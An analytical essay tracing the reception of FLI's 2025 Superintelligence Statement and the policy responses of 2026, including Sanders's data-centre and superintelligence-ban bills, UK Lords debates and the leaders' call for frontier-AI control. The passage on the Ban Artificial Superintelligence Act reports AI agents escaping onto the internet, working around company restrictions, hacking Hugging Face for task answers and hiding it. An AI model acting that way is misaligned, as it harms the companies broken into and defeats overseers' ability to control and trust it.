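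Ball wrote on X that he would have stayed silent if the Statement had simply said "we shouldn't do this ever", and that he was concerned about how research could proceed under an "until proven safe" rule. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the Statement and had assumed that the Statement's conditions were a compromise meant to appeal to people like Ball. Mowshowitz doubted that Ball would have kept quiet.

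### A principle without a policy

Ball prefers to deal with AI in small practical steps. He argued that people in the United States usually build a technology first and learn from using it. Courts handle the early harms, and standards based on that experience eventually become law. He has similarly changed his own positions in response to evidence. He opposed SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on catastrophic risks from AI, because he was not convinced that the next models would pose such risks. Then OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons through problems in steps, and it did much better at biology and cybersecurity. Ball revised his view of the risk and supported SB 53, a narrower bill, the following year. He told Tegmark that if credible experts devised a good test for loss of control, the laboratories would probably run it without a law.

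Tegmark thought this approach had worked for fire and cars but would fail for any technology where one mistake is too many. He argued that nobody suggests selling hydrogen bombs in supermarkets and regulating them after the first war. When Ball pointed out that companies are already liable for the harm they cause, Tegmark asked whom they would pay if humanity were extinct. Ball conceded that lawsuits would not help in that case, and that extreme risks are a classic reason for other kinds of policy. But he had not seen a persuasive account of how AI would cause extinction.

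Tegmark said the Statement's lack of detail was deliberate and compared it to early calls for a ban on child labour. Reformers did not have to define "child" or "labour" first, he argued. Once enough people wanted a ban, there was the political will for experts to draft one. Ball answered that restrictions on child labour are far easier to put into practice. Kokotajlo called the Statement basically common sense and said that much policy work remained. He and others later did some of that work in *AI 2040*, a roadmap for delaying superintelligence, which he discussed on a Lawfare podcast.

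Ball also objected that any worked-out version of the policy "would not feel nice to sign". He is probably right, since many people who oppose superintelligence in principle might hesitate over inspectors in data centres and government limits on computer science. The Statement can therefore create common knowledge that its signatories share a goal, but not that they would accept the measures needed to reach it.

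Mowshowitz defends the Statement even though he thinks the 2023 pause letter did harm. He declined to sign that letter but was glad it existed, which he now calls a mistake. Opponents have used the letter ever since to mock anyone worried about future AI, including people who never wanted a pause. He thinks it also weakened the extinction statement that followed.

Mowshowitz thinks the 2025 text is different because it asks only that nobody build something that might plausibly be a superintelligence under anything like present conditions. The Statement's loudest critics mostly think superintelligence is more than a few years away, so they should expect any reasonable version of the prohibition to have little effect until then. This is a fair reading of the sentence people signed, but a limit of 10²⁴ operations would immediately stop the training of ordinary advanced models. His other reply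 is harder to dismiss. He argues that the critics attack a call for delay because it comes without a safe plan, but would let companies build superintelligence without one.

Shapira thought the whole disagreement came down to the probability of catastrophe. Tegmark put the chance of losing control without regulation at over 90%. Ball put the chance of AI taking over and killing large numbers of people at about 0.01%, although he later said he made up the number on the spot because he does not take the concept seriously.

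Ball's 2026 essay *2023* partly confirms Shapira's diagnosis. He says he would support a ban if he believed that an AI could go from today's knowledge to fully working molecular nanotechnology overnight. He doesn't believe this, because he thinks even extreme intelligence cannot replace experiments. He argues that if rain were about to fall on a dry planet, no mind could work out the exact course of the rivers before the rain had carved it. He adds that taking over the world would also require money, secret knowledge and dealings with many systems that people oversee. A reply, *What if superintelligence is just weak*, objects that AI need only be better than us, not all-powerful, to wipe out humanity. Ball's argument is partly about speed, since people would have time to notice and respond while an AI waited for experiments. But he also wants automated laboratories that can run thousands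 of experiments in parallel, which would shorten the wait.

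## What governments and legislators did

No jurisdiction appears to have banned superintelligence by early December 2026. In January, members of Britain's House of Lords asked their government for a ban. In September, two US legislators introduced a bill to ban it, and the leaders of about twenty countries called for tighter control of advanced AI. How much the Statement contributed to these actions is harder to establish, because so much else happened in AI during the year.

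The best evidence of influence would be a politician who cited the Statement as a reason for acting. Involvement by signatories or FLI staff would also be evidence, though people who worry about superintelligence would probably have been active without the Statement. A demand for the same conditional prohibition would be suggestive, but other groups were campaigning for similar bans. If the politicians gave another reason, such as an accident a few weeks earlier, the Statement probably mattered less.

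### First reactions in Washington and London

Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the Statement a "Stop AI" letter, though it proposed stopping only superintelligence. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a Senate bill from September 2025, a month before the Statement, would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy. According to the summary on Congress Docket, the programme would also help Congress evaluate the risks of artificial superintelligence. A later bill's mention of superintelligence therefore does not by itself show that its sponsors got the idea from FLI.

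The subject came up repeatedly in Britain that winter. In a written answer on 17 December, the minister Baroness Lloyd of Effra told a Conservative peer that the possibility of superintelligence "must be taken seriously" (republished in Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

On 8 January 2026 another Conservative, Lord Fairfax of Cameron, asked the government to prevent the development of superintelligence in the UK and to champion an international agreement prohibiting it. His speech (Parallel Parliament, 2026) began with a warning by the head of MI5 about autonomous AI systems that might evade human control. He thanked the campaign group ControlAI for helping him prepare and quoted the 2023 extinction statement. Lord Goldsmith quoted both the extinction statement and the 2023 pause letter. He said experts had signed the extinction statement "recently", although it was more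 than two and a half years old. Neither peer named the 2025 Statement, which was eleven weeks old and much closer to what they wanted.

Goldsmith came near the Statement's wording when he urged ministers to join the parliamentarians who wanted a prohibition "unless and until we know how it can be controlled". This is roughly the Statement's safety condition, without its requirement for public buy-in. He may have been thinking of the Statement, since several British parliamentarians had signed it, but ControlAI is at least as likely a source, given its part in the speech that opened the debate.

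The government did not change its position. Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026) records the exchange on a question asked on 26 January, in which nobody named the Statement. Lloyd told the Labour peer Lord Hunt of Kings Heath that people still disagreed about what superintelligence is and whether anyone can achieve it. She said regulators should deal with the vast majority of AI "at the point of use". That approach cannot achieve what the Statement calls for, because a system still in development has no users. The Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones pointed out that Labour had promised in its manifesto to introduce binding rules for the most powerful models, and 18 months later had not even published a consultation.

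Three days later Hunt opened a longer debate. *UK govt counters AI superintelligence moratorium call with strategic safety push* (Hersey, 2026) reports that the government dismissed a call there for an international moratorium. Lloyd gave the reasoning in her closing speech, also on Parallel Parliament. She argued that Britain would be safest if it became a global leader in developing and deploying AI, and she declined to speculate about legislation. She mentioned £15 million for research on keeping AI under human control and more than £500 million for British AI start-ups.

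On 3 February another minister, Lord Leong, told the Lords that some experts expected AI to exceed human capabilities by 2030 (Parallel Parliament, 2026). British ministers therefore accepted that the danger might be close but did not agree that development should stop. A guest commentary for RUSI, a defence think tank in London, urged the UK to ban superintelligence at home and then recruit other states.

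### The data centre bill of March 2026

The clearest citation of the Statement in legislation is a quotation in the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the bill in the U.S. Senate on 25 March 2026, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez planned a companion bill in the House.

The bill starts with sixteen findings, mostly about what executives and experts have said. In the last, Sanders writes that Hinton, Bengio and "other technology leaders" have called for a prohibition on superintelligence, and he quotes the Statement's sentence with both conditions. He mentions neither FLI nor the Statement's title. In the finding just before it, he describes the 2023 pause letter in much more detail, giving its title, date, three of its signatories and a long quotation.

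"Technology leaders" is an odd description of a list that included Steve Bannon and several clergy. Sanders relied on the authority of the scientists who signed and did not mention the other signatories.

Sanders's bill would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress passes laws that meet a long list of requirements. These include federal approval of AI products before release, policies to prevent job losses and share the wealth that AI companies generate, and assurance that new data centres would not raise electricity bills or worsen climate change. The bill would also ban the export of AI chips to countries without comparable laws. Like the Statement's prohibition, the moratorium would last until certain conditions were met, but a company could still train a superintelligence in its existing data centres. Congress would have to pass a law expressly ending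 the moratorium, whereas FLI did not specify who would decide when its prohibition should end.

Noor, in *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*, traces the demand for a moratorium on new datacenters to local anger about power bills and water. The demand predates the Statement by at least two months, since towns and counties had been passing temporary bans since August 2025. By March, at least 11 states were considering them. In December, more than 200 advocacy groups, led by the environmental organisation Food and Water Watch, asked Congress for a national moratorium, and Sanders was the first legislator to back them.

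Sanders did connect the bill to wider dangers. In his Senate office's announcement, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, the sponsors present it as a "reasonable pause" in AI development for the safety of humanity. He also told reporters that leading scientists had warned him AI could soon operate beyond human control. But he would almost certainly have introduced the bill even if FLI had published nothing. The quotation shows that his office knew of the Statement and found it useful as support.

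The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee. PBS's *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026) judged the bill unlikely to advance in either chamber.

### Requests from Trump's allies and the laboratories

Bannon, a prominent signatory of the Statement, made a milder public request next. In May, he and more than 60 other allies of President Trump asked Trump to have the most powerful models tested and approved before release, as Axios' *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release* (2026) reports. Their letter asked for something closer to a licensing regime than a prohibition, perhaps because they wanted to request something Trump might grant.

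Most of the White House still favoured light regulation, but Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* describes officials reconsidering their dismissal of AI risk after seeing what a new frontier model could do. (Platformer's author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic.) Seeing the model's abilities was a more immediate cause of this change than the statement, which was seven months old and which the administration had already dismissed.

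In July the administration also heard from people in the industry through the "Pacing the Frontier" petition, which called for tools to slow AI down. Sam Altman told reporters on Capitol Hill that OpenAI researchers had helped shape it. He had also discussed such tools with the White House, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). After that, politicians who wanted expert support for slowing AI in some way could cite people at the AI companies instead of the Statement.

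### The bill to ban superintelligence

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. The proposal is the closest any legislator has come to the Statement's central demand, which makes it the most important case for judging the Statement's influence.

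*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published by Bernie Sanders's Senate office, explains the sponsors' reasons at length but does not mention the Statement. It cites events of that summer, when OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all acknowledged cases in which their AI broke into other companies' systems. In the worst case, more than 1,000 OpenAI agents got onto the internet on their own in July and exchanged tens of thousands of messages while working around the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. Axios adds that the agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find answers to a task they had been set, and tried to hide what they were doing.

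Sanders and Casar also argued that the companies had broken their promises. Meta had said it would "stop development" of systems it could not operate safely, and OpenAI and Anthropic had made similar commitments. The sponsors presented the bill as a way to hold the companies to these commitments. Common Dreams described the bill as a response to a "rash of incidents".

This is strong evidence that the incidents explain the timing. They do not fully explain the remedy, since a legislator alarmed by a break-in could have asked for better security or mandatory reporting. Sanders chose a ban on superintelligence, a demand from the Statement that he had quoted in his own bill six months earlier. The Statement plausibly helped make a ban an option he would consider, but ControlAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute were promoting similar bans, and Sanders has not credited any of the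 three.

Unlike the Statement's ban, Sanders's is permanent, so neither scientific consensus nor public support would lift it, although Congress could repeal it. That suits signatories who never want superintelligence built, but not those who, like Bengio, might accept it once it is safe. Sanders said that people throughout the world must determine the future of AI, which resembles the Statement's condition of public buy-in, but his bill gives them no formal part in the decision.

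The bill's definition of superintelligence changed during September. Sanders and Casar's first summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. A system no better than an ordinary professional might have qualified. The bill they introduced on 23 September covered systems that beat humans in most domains or tasks, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). That is close to the lower threshold in FLI's press release. A second definition in the bill covers any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, however it performs on other tasks.

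The bill would also pause work on less capable AI. Stan reports that the pause would apply to systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. This is ten times the limit in the treaty by Scher and colleagues, and high enough to exclude DeepSeek-R1. The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written its rules, so a president could prolong it by leaving the department's posts empty. After the pause, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison.

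It is less clear how the bill would treat what its sponsors call "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to deceive humans, to modify its own functions or to help design weapons of mass destruction. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes a ban on systems with these traits, but Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign for the department to watch. The difference matters because existing models can already deceive people.

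A few employees of AI laboratories endorsed the bill. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), an Associated Press report, names Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking for himself. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, who had signed the May letter with Bannon, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but told Roll Call he preferred "a more measured approach".

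Sanders spoke on 15 September at the Pro-Human Assembly, a conference that FLI lists among its own projects. Fortune reports that he attended an AI conference alongside Bannon and other Republicans that week, apparently the same event. FLI had hoped the Statement would encourage alliances like this. But Sanders had announced his bill twelve days before his speech, and he and Bannon were already united in opposing data centres.

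The bill had no number when Roll Call reported on it on 23 September, and it was unlikely to pass in the Republican-controlled Congress. Like the March bill, it will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

By then AI had become a campaign issue. Fortune describes likely 2028 presidential candidates hurrying to publish plans for regulating it. The same month, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives" in a post that drew more than 150 million views, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*. Politicians had so many recent reasons to act that it is very difficult to isolate the effect of a statement from the previous October.

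### The leaders' call and Trump's refusal

On 21 September 2026, a group of national leaders headed by those of Norway and Finland published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They want companies to accept mandatory testing and independent evaluation before releasing a model, and governments to agree on common standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore a new international institution that could set standards, help verify compliance and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

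The leaders do not propose a prohibition, use the word "superintelligence" or cite the Statement. Their stated reasons are that AI systems have recently got around safeguards and broken into real systems, and that "leading scientists and executives" are warning about the pace of development. The mention of executives fits "Pacing the Frontier" better than the Statement, which almost no leading industry executive had signed.

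Sources differ on how many countries signed the call. The Finnish president's page lists 22 names on 21 September, but two of them are Finnish and one is the president of the European Commission, which leaves 20 countries. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists 21 countries and the Commission a day later. The call was open to new signatures, so one more country may have joined by then. FLI reported 22 countries on 24 September, probably because it counted every name as a country.

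The missing countries matter more than the exact total. Stanciuc notes that the United States, China, the UK, France, Japan and India had not signed. Andy Burnham, by then prime minister, said that week that he wanted to broker a global agreement on AI during the UK's G20 presidency. This was more ambitious than the position ministers had taken in January.

Trump rejected this approach in a speech to the UN General Assembly on 22 September. He repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI, said that whoever wins superintelligence "wins", and proposed dropping "artificial" from the term because it "makes it sound fake". Tegmark had hoped to make the pursuit of superintelligence disreputable, but eleven months later the president was naming it as a national goal. Sanders urged Trump to agree limits with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, who was in Washington that week on a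 state visit.

### What FLI wanted by then

FLI's own demands had changed considerably by the time it responded to the leaders. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, Aguirre (2026), by then FLI's president and chief executive, welcomed the calls for coordination but wanted every country to go further at once. He asked for licensing regimes that require companies to guarantee that a system is safe and controllable before they develop it and again before they release it. He wanted companies to be liable for harm, with criminal liability for executives when the harm is significant, and wanted countries to bar companies that could not meet basic safety requirements from their markets. He also called for a halt to the most dangerous capabilities, in particular recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems that then do the same.

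Four days later, FLI's policy director published a narrower list in *We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel, 2026). He warned governments not to shield AI companies from liability and asked them to invest in hardware that could verify a future US-China agreement. He also backed a proposal by the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, to limit recursive self-improvement until research has made it safe.

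Neither text repeats the Statement's demand. The licensing rules resemble those Tegmark defended against Dean Ball in November 2025, which also left out public buy-in, so the move away from that demand was under way within weeks of the Statement's launch. A halt to recursive self-improvement would achieve part of what the Statement asks for, because it would block what many researchers consider the fastest route to superintelligence. Legislators could also write such a halt into law without first defining superintelligence.

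Governments moved towards testing and standards instead. On 9 November the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands signed the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), together with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, including loss of control, and to publishing the non-sensitive results. They also endorsed independent evaluation and oversight by national authorities. They credit earlier efforts with helping to prepare for this, including the leaders' call, the Security Council's September meeting on AI and the safety commitments that companies made at a summit in Seoul, but they do not list the Statement. Bengio signed the declaration for his non-profit, LawZero.
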